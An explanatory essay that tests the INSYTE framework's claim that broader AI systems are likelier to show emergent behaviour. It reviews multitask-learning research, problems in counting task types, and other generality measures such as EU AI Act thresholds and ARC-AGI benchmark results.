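# Functional breadth in AI systems and whether wider task coverage produces emergent behaviour

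## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Functional breadth is the range of work an AI system can do: how many types of task it performs, how many types of result it produces, and how many objectives and constraints it has to take into account. A program that only transcribes speech has very little, while an assistant that transcribes meetings, writes code and books flights has much more. Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) wrote in *INSYTE* that "greater functional breadth may increase the likelihood of emergent behaviour", reasoning that a system can learn general principles from a range of tasks. Emergent behaviour here means behaviour that nobody trained the system to produce or wrote into its specification, though the term also has stricter senses.

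INSYTE (for "intelligent systems") is a scheme for classifying AI systems, from rule-based systems to agents that run on large language models. Its sixteen authors work mostly at the University of York, in computer science, philosophy and law, with a few from a hospital trust and from industry. A user scores a system from 0 to 5 on each of eight characteristics, one of which is breadth, and plots the scores on a radar chart. The University of York's *INSYTE* web page lists two main purposes, communication between the people involved with a system and safety engineering. Safety engineers have to produce a safety case, which sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system will be safe enough where people plan to use it. The sentence about breadth matters to them because, if it is right, a team that adds a function to a system should expect more than the hazards of that one function.

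However, the sentence is an aside in a definition, and its only citation is to a survey article. Porter and colleagues asked sixteen people who tried the framework before publication whether it was usable and useful, but the answers can't show whether breadth has the effect described. This is not a serious fault in a classification scheme, but support for the claim has to come from elsewhere, chiefly from research on how neural networks learn.

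### How engineers train a network

The *International AI Safety Report* is an assessment of general-purpose AI by more than 100 independent experts. Its latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units, or neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. During training, the network produces an output for each example, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This process repeats an enormous number of times, and nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows.

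As data passes through a network's layers, the network turns it into an internal numerical form called a representation. In a network for images, the early layers may respond to edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these to pick out faces or objects. These features arise during training because they reduce the network's error, not because engineers choose them. Much of the argument about breadth depends on the fact that a feature learned for one task is available to every other task the same network performs.

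Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next word in a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more specific dataset, traditionally thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of a single task. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts something, a reward signal scores the attempt, and training makes well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The stages after pretraining are called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. Developers can widen the range of training tasks at any of these stages, so counting only what went into pretraining would miss part of that range.

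Engineers find out what a network has learned by testing it on data they left out of its training. Usually they set aside some examples of the task they trained it on, such as a few hundred photographs of cats and dogs out of many thousands. A held-out task is a harder test because they leave the whole task out of training, so success depends on something carrying over from other tasks, which researchers call transfer. A network can sort new photographs of cats and dogs perfectly and be useless on X-rays. Transfer can also be negative, in which case training on one task makes the network worse at another.

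### History: from multitask learning to GPT-3

In the 1990s, the usual method in machine learning was to break a large problem into parts and train on each part separately. In *Multitask Learning*, Caruana (1997) argued that this discarded useful information, and trained single networks on several related tasks at once, with all outputs sharing one hidden layer between input and output. In one experiment, the main task was to predict a steering direction from a simulated strip of road 32 pixels wide. Caruana added eight more outputs, including the position of the road's left edge and whether the road had one lane or two. With the same training images, the network's steering error was 15.9% lower than that of the best network trained on steering alone. On images of doors from a robot's camera, the error in locating the doorknob fell by 23.5%. A third test predicted the risk of death from pneumonia,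 using as extra outputs laboratory results that doctors would have only after admitting the patient. Predictions improved again, though by less. Caruana also checked that the benefit came from the information in the extra tasks and not just from having more outputs. Some tasks gained nothing, such as judging the brightness of the roadside, where the network did no better than single-task networks.

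Two decades later, researchers at OpenAI applied the idea to language. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, cited Caruana and suspected that training on one task at a time was a major reason why AI systems were "narrow experts" and not "competent generalists". The two most ambitious multitask projects in language had used 10 and 17 pairings of a dataset with an objective, and Radford and colleagues thought that hundreds or thousands might be necessary. They instead used ordinary web pages, which already contain tasks. A page that quotes a French sentence and then gives the English demonstrates translation, and a model that has learned to translate will predict the English better. They trained GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of such text. On a reading-comprehension test, it matched or beat three of four comparison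 systems without using the test's 127,000 or more training examples, although OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that it did worse than specialised systems on tasks such as translation and summarisation. GPT-3 followed a year later with 175 billion weights, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, gave it each task purely as text, with an instruction and between zero and about a hundred examples, and did not change its weights. GPT-3 could do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words, and use a new word in a sentence after a single definition. Brown and colleagues called learning a task from the input in this way in-context learning.

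### The claim as four premises

Caruana's extra tasks improved a network's performance on steering, a task it had trained on. GPT-3 did things for which it had received no separate training. The INSYTE sentence needs both effects, and something further. Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. Systems can be ordered by breadth.
2. Training on more task types leads one system to find structure that the tasks share.
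3. That structure also works outside the training tasks.
4. Broader systems are therefore likelier to do things that nobody trained or specified.

Porter and colleagues express the whole idea in one sentence, so this list of premises is a reconstruction. But any one premise can be false while the others are true, and different evidence bears on each.

Systems have to be ordered by breadth before anyone can ask what accompanies greater breadth, because "broader" must mean something definite. INSYTE counts three different things (task types, output types and decision criteria), and a system can have many of one and few of another.

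Caruana's results are encouraging evidence of shared structure, but a network with enough weights could in principle learn twenty tasks by using a separate part of itself for each. Caruana saw that something like this can happen on a small scale, with some hidden units specialising in one or a few tasks while the weights connecting them to the other tasks stay small. The tasks in the steering experiment were also closely related, all of them questions about the same strip of road, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when tasks are as different as summarising a report and stitching a wound.

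GPT-2 and GPT-3 are uncertain evidence that learned structure works outside the training tasks, because it is hard to say which tasks were outside. Web text contains sums, translations and word puzzles, so a task that nobody separately trained the model to do may still have appeared many times in pretraining. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for copies of their test questions and found that the overlap made little difference on most of the datasets. That rules out a good deal of plain memorising, but the same type of task could still have appeared in different words. Brown and colleagues' terminology is deliberately neutral on whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises a pattern from training.

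The other reason is that these experiments varied the size of the model, not the range of tasks. Radford and colleagues trained four models, with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, on the same collection of web text, and performance across tasks rose with size. Brown and colleagues likewise compared GPT-3 with smaller versions of itself. These findings are about capacity, whereas a test of breadth would keep the model and the amount of data fixed and vary the number of task types in the data.

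The last premise infers surprising behaviour from competence, and that inference needs more support. A general principle, in the sense that matters here, gives *correct* behaviour on new tasks, whereas safety engineers worry mainly about incorrect or dangerous behaviour. One could even argue that learning general principles makes a system more predictable. For example, a system that has learned the rule for addition is easier to predict on an unfamiliar sum than one that has memorised a table of answers. The reasoning most directly supports the claim that broad training produces unplanned abilities. Whether those abilities lead to unwanted conduct also depends on other factors, including what the system has permission to do and what its users ask of it.

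The claim is also hedged. It concerns likelihood, so neither a broad system that never surprises anyone nor a narrow system that does would refute it. Testing it would require comparing systems that differ in breadth but are otherwise alike.

### The job and the training behind it

Users of INSYTE choose a system's level of functional breadth according to how its makers intend to deploy it, so the level describes the system's intended job. But the explanation Porter and colleagues attach to functional breadth is about learning, and what a system can learn depends on the range of task types in its training, or its task coverage. A system's functional breadth can differ greatly from its task coverage.

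One of the paper's own worked examples shows that a system with a low breadth score may still have been trained widely. CLARA is an assistant that telephones patients, for instance to check for complications after an operation, and flags those who need a human to follow up. In the version called CLARA 2, a single large language model runs the call from instructions in a prompt. It gets 2 out of 5 for breadth because it conducts one kind of clinical conversation, explains its conclusions and writes a summary. But large language models are usually trained on text about nearly everything. If wide training yields general principles, CLARA 2 already has them, along with any unplanned abilities they bring. It might well help a patient with a tax return unless its designers had taken steps to prevent that.

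CLARA 4 can also order tests, book scans and prescribe medicine, and it scores 4. The extra breadth comes from connecting several language-model agents to software tools. Such an upgrade can leave the underlying model's weights unchanged, in which case the score doubles without the system learning anything new.

A system can also be broad without any shared learning. A solar-farm inspection robot in the same paper scores 3, higher than CLARA 2. It uses a textbook route-planning algorithm, fixed rules for avoiding obstacles and an image classifier for spotting defects. What the classifier learns about cracked panels doesn't carry over to the other two parts, because neither of them learns.

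The INSYTE sentence can be defended in a way that avoids this difficulty. In their discussion of safety, Porter and colleagues say that dangerous behaviour could come from interactions between a system's adaptiveness, its diverse outputs and a changing environment. A system with more functions has more ways for those functions to interfere with each other. That would apply to the solar-farm robot as much as to CLARA 4, and it doesn't depend on either system learning general principles. This is a plausible reason to expect surprises from a system with many jobs, but it is not the reason given in the sentence. Evidence for it would have to come from studying deployed systems, whereas the learning explanation has to be tested by experiments on training. Results from those experiments apply to an INSYTE score only to the extent that the range of a system's jobs tracks the range of its training.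 The two hardly correspond in a single-purpose product with a general-purpose language model inside, so the product's low breadth score should give a safety engineer little reassurance.

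## Breadth as a count of task types, output types and decision criteria

In INSYTE, Porter and colleagues score breadth by counting a system's task types, output types and decision criteria. A task is the specific problem that a system addresses, such as spotting an anomaly in an X-ray or transcribing a conversation. An output is the result of processing an input, such as a classification, a transcript or a physical manoeuvre. Variants of the same task count as one task type, and variants of the same output count as one output type. For a robot that helps people with everyday care, dressing someone and feeding someone are different task types, while its various ways of raising an arm belong to a single output type. Decision criteria are the objectives and constraints that a system has to take into account. An automated driving system that has to keep the journey short, limit its environmental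 impact and drive safely has three decision criteria.

These counts translate into six levels. A system can qualify for a level through its task types, its output types or its decision criteria.

| Level | Task types or output types | Decision criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | One | One |
| 1 | Variants of one | Variants of one |
| 2 | A few, typically fewer than five | A few |
| 3 | Variants of a few | Variants of a few |
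| 4 | Many | Multiple |
| 5 | Variants of many, or many task types | Variants of multiple |

The scale has three bands (one, a few, many), and a system moves up a level within a band if it also handles variants. The wording of the lowest levels is slightly awkward because a task type is by definition a set of variants, so a system that performs "one task type" (Level 0) should already perform variants of a task (Level 1). The examples make the intention clearer. A Level 0 surgical robot sews one line of sutures in one kind of operation, and a Level 5 robot can carry out the whole suite of tasks that surgery involves.

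The steps between levels are also uneven. A system that handles fifty variants of one task stays at Level 1, while a system that handles two unrelated tasks, with no variants of either, is at Level 2. The levels rank systems by breadth but don't measure how much they differ, so Level 4 doesn't mean twice as broad as Level 2.

### Breadth, depth and the other dimensions

INSYTE scores depth separately from breadth. Depth is the number and complexity of the sub-tasks or processing steps that go into a task or output. A vehicle that only holds a fixed speed has a depth of 0, while a system that draws up multi-stage plans and revises them as conditions change could reach 5. A system can be deep without being broad. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) point out that a model which only recommends content may have trillions of weights, and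 compare it to a large company that delivers one service but still needs accountants, a sales team and a personnel department.

Adaptiveness is how well a system copes with uncertainty and change during operation. Environmental diversity is the variety of objects, people, physical conditions and rules that the system can detect around it, and of the interactions between them. Two further scores cover independence from humans. One rises as operators need to intervene less, and the other rises as they need to monitor less. Porter and colleagues gave these scores to three components of an automated driving system and to the four versions of CLARA, the assistant that telephones patients:

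| System | Breadth | Depth | Adaptiveness | Environmental diversity | Independence from intervention | Independence from oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Highway overtaking | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Traffic intersections | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| CLARA 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| CLARA 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| CLARA 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
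| CLARA 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

Breadth differs from independence. The intersections component is the broadest system in the table but the least independent, because it is at an early stage of development and people have to watch it continuously. CLARA 2 and CLARA 3 are equally broad, but CLARA 3 is less deep and less adaptive because fixed rules steer much of its conversation.

Breadth is hard to separate from depth. In ten of the paper's eleven worked examples, counting four versions of the solar-farm robot, depth is at least as high as breadth. Porter and colleagues expect the two to be linked, because a system that balances several criteria needs deeper processing and a system with several tasks has to coordinate them. In the driving components, adaptiveness and environmental diversity also rise with breadth. If the intersections component surprised its engineers more often than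 emergency braking did, the cause might be its breadth, the complexity of each decision or the variety of junctions. Comparing INSYTE scores alone wouldn't be enough to distinguish these explanations.

### The ratings and some hard cases

The driving scores fit the level descriptions well. Emergency braking gets 1 because it has one task type, reducing collisions, at different speeds and for different kinds of obstacle. Highway overtaking gets 3 for a few related tasks with variants, namely changing lane, adapting speed and keeping a safe distance. The intersections component gets 5. It stops, yields, merges, turns across traffic, handles pedestrian crossings and performs emergency manoeuvres at many kinds of junction, and it has to balance safety, legality, time and local driving norms.

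CLARA's ratings match the level descriptions less closely. CLARA 1 conducts a scripted call, such as a check for complications after one type of routine surgery, and uses text classifiers to sort the patient's replies into predefined categories. Porter and colleagues credit it with "a few output types", the wording of Level 2, but rate it 1. Perhaps they gave more weight to its single conversation and its single decision criterion, which is whether to flag the patient for a human. They credit CLARA 4, which can also order tests and prescribe medicine, with "variants of many different task types", almost exactly the description of Level 5, but rate it 4.

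The solar-farm robot raises a similar problem. Its third version has about six task types, including path planning, obstacle avoidance, sending alerts and updating its own models. It scores 3, although "a few" typically means fewer than five. The fourth version has about as many task types and scores 4. All these ratings are within a level or two of what the wording suggests, and Porter and colleagues acknowledge that scoring takes judgement. But CLARA 1 and CLARA 2 are only one level apart, so an error of one level is enough to erase the difference between them.

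Some of the difficulty comes from the scale itself. The descriptions of Levels 4 and 5 both cover a system that performs many task types, so a system with many task types and no variants could correctly receive either score.

The word "or" causes a larger problem because one system can fit two levels. A route planner that only produces routes, but weighs journey time, fuel, tolls, safety, noise and roadworks, fits the wording of Level 0 by task types and of Level 4 by decision criteria. Porter and colleagues give no rule for combining the counts, and their rating of CLARA 1 doesn't follow the natural rule of taking the highest level. The short description of breadth in the online *INSYTE Framework Worksheet* mentions task types and output types but not decision criteria.

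This ambiguity matters because the claim about emergent behaviour depends on a system learning general principles across a range of tasks. The route planner has only one task to learn from, however many criteria it weighs. If it scores a 4 because of those criteria, the high score is unrelated to the proposed mechanism. Anyone testing the claim should therefore count task types separately from decision criteria.

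CLARA 2 scores only 2, despite running on a large language model, because INSYTE rates a system's intended job. People sometimes use systems for other jobs. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) gives the example of AI Dungeon, a fantasy role-playing game that ran on GPT-3. With the right prompts, players could get the game to do the other things GPT-3 could do. To account for such cases, Porter and colleagues suggest comparing a system's intended scores with how people actually use it.

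When testing whether breadth leads to emergent behaviour, it is better to count only the tasks a system was intended to do. If the count included every ability that turned up, each unplanned ability would raise the breadth score. Broad systems would then have more unplanned abilities partly by definition, making the test circular.

### What the evaluation tested

Two co-authors who had not helped define the levels first tried INSYTE on familiar systems, including ChatGPT and the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Sixteen participants then evaluated it in two rounds, of seven and nine people. They were researchers, doctors, engineers and safety specialists, and half had at least ten years' experience. Each used the online worksheet to score a system, such as a robotaxi, a medical triage tool or an air traffic control system, and then answered ten questions.

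In the second round, eight of the nine participants (89%) found breadth acceptably easy to score. Porter and colleagues counted "easy", "quite easy" and "some effort" as acceptable, reasoning that thinking properly about a system always takes some effort. Most participants chose "quite easy" for breadth. Of the eight dimensions, all but breadth, depth and adaptiveness reached 100%.

One participant found breadth and depth "quite difficult" because the level descriptions used the words "tasks", "outputs" and "decision criteria" without explaining them. Porter and colleagues responded by adding definitions to the paper. They also added the driving, CLARA and solar-farm cases because participants asked for more worked examples. These improvements came after the evaluation, so the 89% figure doesn't show how well people score breadth using the definitions.

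Some participants also struggled to choose between Levels 2 and 3, particularly for breadth and depth. On the breadth scale, these levels differ only in whether the system handles variants of its few task types, so the choice depends on what counts as a variant rather than a new type. Porter and colleagues recommend that people with different expertise score a system together and write down their reasons. When two neighbouring levels both seem to fit, they say scorers can choose the higher one to avoid underestimating the risk. This is sensible advice for a safety engineer, but it biases the measurement upwards. It would also raise their own ratings of CLARA 1 to 2, the same as CLARA 2, and of CLARA 4 to 5.

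Porter and colleagues don't report whether two people scoring the same system would choose the same level. Researchers would need to know this before comparing scores from different teams. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University has tested how consistently people use other classification frameworks. In CSET's *Classifying AI Systems*, users were better at classifying where a system was deployed than at classifying its technical characteristics. They also judged autonomy more consistently and accurately when the levels were labelled "action", "decision" and "perception" rather than "high", "medium" and "low". The first result is encouraging for INSYTE because breadth concerns the job a system has in deployment. The second is less encouraging because "a few" and "many" are closer to "low" and "high" than to labels that describe what a system does.

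### What counts as one task

The definitions still leave the user to decide where one task type ends and another begins. Porter and colleagues treat tasks as variants when they are "not functionally distinct", but give no procedure for deciding this. Their examples divide some work more finely than other work. They count stopping, yielding and merging at a junction as different task types, although a driver might think of them all as getting across, but they treat CLARA 2's telephone call as one kind of conversation, even though it includes building rapport, asking about symptoms and deciding when to stop. CLARA 2 would probably have scored more than 2 if they had divided the call as finely as the junction.

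How tasks are divided into types also affects the boundary between breadth and depth. The ratings of CLARA 1 list judging whether a symptom is significant both as an output type, which counts towards breadth, and as a sub-task, which counts towards depth. With a finer list of task types, the steps of a deep task can count as breadth.

An agreed list of tasks might settle such questions. Uuk and colleagues looked for one while considering how European regulators could identify general-purpose AI. One candidate was O\*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Release 31.0 has 18,838 task statements, 2,087 detailed work activities and 332 intermediate work activities, which group similar work under broader headings. A system that could do all the work in the database would therefore count as performing nearly 19,000 tasks or a few hundred, depending on which list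 its makers used.

None of these lists is obviously the right one. O*NET's *Task Statements* ties each task to exactly one occupation, so work shared by two occupations can appear twice. Uuk and colleagues found separate statements for "recommending" economic policies and "advising" on them, which most people would call the same task. A coarser list can also split an item that a finer list combines. One statement for teachers of adults covers observing and evaluating students' work to judge their progress and suggest improvements. In O*NET's *Tasks to DWAs*, which matches task statements to detailed work activities, this statement corresponds to two activities, monitoring students' performance and evaluating their work. Items on the same list can also differ greatly in scope. O*NET's *IWA Reference*, the list of intermediate activities, includes both "Study details of artistic productions"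 and "Read documents or materials to inform work processes", the second of which is part of almost any office job.

The choice of task list can change which of two programs counts as broader. Suppose a company sells a letter writer, which drafts complaints, invitations, reminders, references, thank-you notes and apologies, and an office helper, which transcribes meetings, checks invoices, translates leaflets and books rooms. The letter writer has six tasks on a fine list with a separate entry for each kind of letter, but only one on a coarse list with a single entry for writing letters. The office helper has four tasks on both lists.

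| Program | Fine list | Coarse list |
|---|---|---|
| Letter writer | Six task types: at least Level 4 | Variants of one task type: Level 1 |
| Office helper | Four task types: Level 2 | Four task types: Level 2 |

The letter writer is the broader program on the fine list and the narrower one on the coarse list. The choice of list can therefore change which of two systems ranks as broader, as well as their scores.

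Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, reaches a related conclusion by formal argument. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI with abilities as general as a person's. Majumdar argues that the term has no definite meaning until someone specifies a set of tasks, how often each comes up, a measure of performance and a limit on resources. One of his measures of generality is a system's average performance:

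$$G_\mu(A;B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

Here Π is how well system A performs task τ within a resource budget B, and the average is over tasks drawn from the mix μ. Suppose each program in the example does its own work perfectly and fails at everything else. If 90% of requests are for letters, the letter writer scores 0.9 and the office helper 0.1. If 90% are for the office helper's tasks, the scores swap. Unlike INSYTE's count, this measure accounts for how well a system performs and how often each task comes up, but it still depends on someone's choice of tasks.

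One could try to avoid that choice by counting what a system offers its users. El-Mhamdi and colleagues consider a language model that translates messages on a social media platform. Its use could be described as "social media", "translation" or "next-token predictions" (a token is a word or part of a word), and how general the system seems depends on the description. They lean towards counting the tasks that outside users can request through a program's interface, though they admit this is not fully rigorous. This method works reasonably well for conventional software, where each function has its own command. A language model may have only one command, which takes in text and returns text, so it can count as specialised even if people use it for hundreds of different jobs.

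Some comparisons hold whichever list one uses. CLARA 4 does everything that CLARA 2 does and more, so no way of dividing up the tasks could make CLARA 4 the narrower system. Researchers can get the same guarantee in an experiment by adding to an initial set of training tasks. The guarantee doesn't apply when neither system does the other's work. The intersections component scores 5 for breadth and CLARA 4 scores 4, but a different division of their tasks could reverse that order.

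## Other definitions and measures of how general a system is

Uuk and colleagues, who wanted a test that European regulators could apply, sorted the alternatives to INSYTE's scale for measuring how general an AI system is into four approaches. A regulator could count the distinct tasks a system can perform (quantity), check how well it performs them (performance), see how easily it takes on new tasks (adaptability), or look for abilities that appear only in larger versions of a system (emergence). They suggest setting a threshold for each approach and treating a system as general-purpose if it passes any of them, though they think the four work best together.

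The approaches can disagree about the same system, and not all of them are useful for testing whether breadth makes emergent behaviour likelier.

### Quantity and performance

Counting tasks is the easiest approach to explain. One proposal that Uuk and colleagues discuss would set the threshold at, for example, ten tasks from an official EU list. But somebody would have to write the list and update it as new products appeared, and a developer who wanted to avoid regulation could limit a system to nine tasks. A count also doesn't measure how well a system does each task. Uuk and colleagues point out that a rudimentary autocomplete program could in theory write the rest of a complex report, but would do it badly.

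One remedy is to count only the tasks that a system does well enough. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) does this in a scheme for tracking progress towards AGI. It defines generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance, set by comparison with people. An "emerging" system is at least as good as an unskilled person, and a "competent" one matches the median skilled adult. The highest of the three levels above these is "superhuman", meaning better than everyone. Each level has a narrow and a general version, and AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is an example of a narrow superhuman system.

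Under this definition, a system's breadth depends on the standard used. Morris and colleagues rated the language models of 2023, such as ChatGPT, as emerging and general. They also listed the leading language models as competent and narrow, because they matched skilled adults on only a few tasks, such as short essays and simple coding. Both ratings are correct, since the models meet a higher standard on fewer tasks. Anyone who calls one system broader than another should therefore say how well a system has to do a task for the task to count.

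Morris and colleagues also rate a system on what it could do, even if nobody deploys it for that, whereas INSYTE rates it on its intended job. The language model inside CLARA 2 could therefore count as general in their scheme, despite CLARA 2's low breadth score.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, call this scheme a valuable starting point but object to its two-way split. They argue that generality comes in degrees and that forecasting a system's effects requires knowing how general it is. They propose five levels of generality, plus a level zero for systems that can't perform a task in any domain, and rate four systems.

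| Level | What the system can do | Systems rated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One specific task, with no transfer even to closely related domains | AlphaGo |
| 2 | A closely related set of tasks | Waymo's self-driving car |
| 3 | Tasks in several domains that need different cognitive abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| 4 | Tasks in most domains of human cognition | None |
| 5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

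These ratings differ sharply from INSYTE's. Porter and colleagues gave a component that only handles driving at junctions 5 out of 5 for breadth, while Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave a whole self-driving car a 2. INSYTE counts merging, yielding and stopping as separate task types, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat all driving and navigation as one domain. Neither scale is wrong, but a study of whether broad systems surprise people more could get opposite results from the two.

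Access to tools also affects ratings on the two scales differently. In INSYTE, access to medical software helped raise CLARA's breadth from 2 to 4. In Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools is one level above ChatGPT-3.5 in autonomy, ability to affect its surroundings and goal complexity, but the two have the same generality rating. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's generality scale is closer to measuring the kinds of thinking a system can do than the number of functions it has. Its drawback is that Level 3 is too wide, ranging from a model that can handle a few domains to one that falls just short of handling most domains.

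*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems in ten domains, each worth up to 10 percentage points. The domains are drawn from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which uses a century of test results to divide human intelligence into broad abilities.

| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
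|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to continually learn new information and keep it. This weakness would be easy to miss in a list of occupational tasks, because remembering the previous day is an unstated requirement of most such tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the abilities but leave the choice of test questions open, so assessors can use the best tests available at the time, but two assessors may choose different questions and get different scores.

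The total is a poor measure of breadth, though. A system that scored 5 in every domain would get 50%, and so would one that was perfect in five domains and scored zero in the rest. GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4 partly by improving in domains where GPT-4 was already fairly good, such as reading and writing, and partly by scoring in three domains where GPT-4 got zero. Only the second gain is clearly an increase in breadth, and it is visible only in the separate domain scores.

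The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, avoids the problem by not combining scores into a total. Its AI Capability Indicators rate AI from 1 to 5 on nine separate scales, including language, creativity, vision and manipulation of objects. But systems with the same rating on one scale can still differ greatly. ChatGPT 4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO both get 2 for social interaction. ChatGPT has strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO has a body and a basic identity but is worse at solving social problems. Equal scores for overall breadth would be even weaker evidence that two systems are alike.

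### General-purpose models in EU law

Regulators have to decide whether or not a system counts as general-purpose. An early draft of the EU's AI Act covered systems that perform "generally applicable functions" such as translation or pattern detection, and Uuk and colleagues feared this might include methods as simple as linear regression. In a survey they cite, 45% of EU start-ups thought their systems were general-purpose under the draft, and 13% weren't sure.

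The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires a general-purpose AI model to display "significant generality" and to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently, but it sets no minimum for the number of tasks or the level of competence. As a rule of thumb, European Commission guidelines published in July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

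Computing power is practical to regulate because developers know roughly how much they used, but it measures the effort that went into training, not the range of tasks a model can do. The Commission recognises this and gives the example of a model that was trained with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold, but is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech. The threshold also has to change as training methods improve, because developers can then produce an equally capable model with fewer operations.

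The Act distinguishes a general-purpose model from the systems that companies build on it, so a product with one narrow task, like CLARA 2, can contain a model that the Act classes as general-purpose.

### Adaptability and the ARC tests

Adaptability is how easily a system takes on a task it didn't previously do. Uuk and colleagues contrast a face-recognition system, which is useless without a picture of a face, with a general-purpose system that can learn to classify new kinds of object from a description or a few examples. Adaptability can be measured in systems that work with language, images or robots, without a complete list of tasks. The test tasks must be new to the system, though, and such tasks are hard to find for a model trained on much of the web.

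François Chollet, an AI researcher, made the strongest case for this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill alone says little about intelligence, because a developer can "buy" almost any level of skill at a fixed task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. A chess program may beat every human and be unable to learn draughts. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system turns what it already has into skill at new tasks. In simplified form:

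$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Generalisation difficulty is how much a task differs from anything the system has encountered. Each task counts only to the extent that the system reaches a given level of skill at it. If two systems master the same unfamiliar game, the one that needed ten practice rounds scores higher than the one that needed ten thousand.

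The formula is hard to calculate for a real system, so Chollet also created a test, ARC, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Every puzzle has its own rule, and the final test puzzles are secret. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format but is harder. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, puts the solver in small interactive games without stating the rules or the goal.

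AI systems have now largely solved ARC-AGI-2. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% in the 2026 competition and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, reached 91.25%. The winning score a year earlier was 24.03%. The best entry in the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%.

The scores for commercial models depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, and the run cost about $26,000. EconoTimes (2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with a different setup, called a provider adapter. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100% with an adapter.

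OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains how much a harness can affect a model's score. One setting let an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, keep its reasoning from previous moves, and the other condensed the record as it grew long. With these settings and the same weights, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. A model that forgets why it made its last move will struggle to learn a game, however well it reasons. An ARC-AGI-3 score therefore describes a model together with its harness, including its memory and tools, and a low score may reflect the harness more than the model.

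Open-source systems rely on similar aids. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes entries built on a Chinese open-weight language model. The entries scored 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard and 75.56 on the ARC-AGI-3 one. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, each agent tries short sequences of actions to test its guesses about the rules, then saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable code to files for later use. The agents are not trained on the test games, so everything they learn about a game is in their notes and input. Frieder attributes the results to many complementary design choices rather than any single component.

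These results are good evidence that AI systems can work out rules they have never seen, which is part of what INSYTE's claim about general principles requires. They are much weaker as measures of breadth, because the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles have different rules but the same format, so they all count as one task type on a coarse list of tasks. A team that knows the format can spend a year designing a system for it, and the rise from 24% to 91% partly reflects such work. The winning system may only be able to solve grid puzzles.

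The scores also don't measure efficiency in quite Chollet's sense. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots performance against cost per task, which favours systems that solve puzzles cheaply. But Chollet's formula also divides by the system's prior knowledge and experience, which for a large language model includes a vast amount of text. A model could be cheap to run on each puzzle because its developers had already paid to give it that experience during training.

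### Emergence as a criterion

Under the emergence criterion, a system is general-purpose if it develops abilities that smaller versions lacked. Uuk and colleagues define emergence as when "quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior", for example when a model with 100 billion weights can do a task that a similar model with 1 billion can't. They cite a count of more than 100 such abilities in language models, including modified arithmetic and answering questions about physics, although researchers dispute how suddenly they appear.

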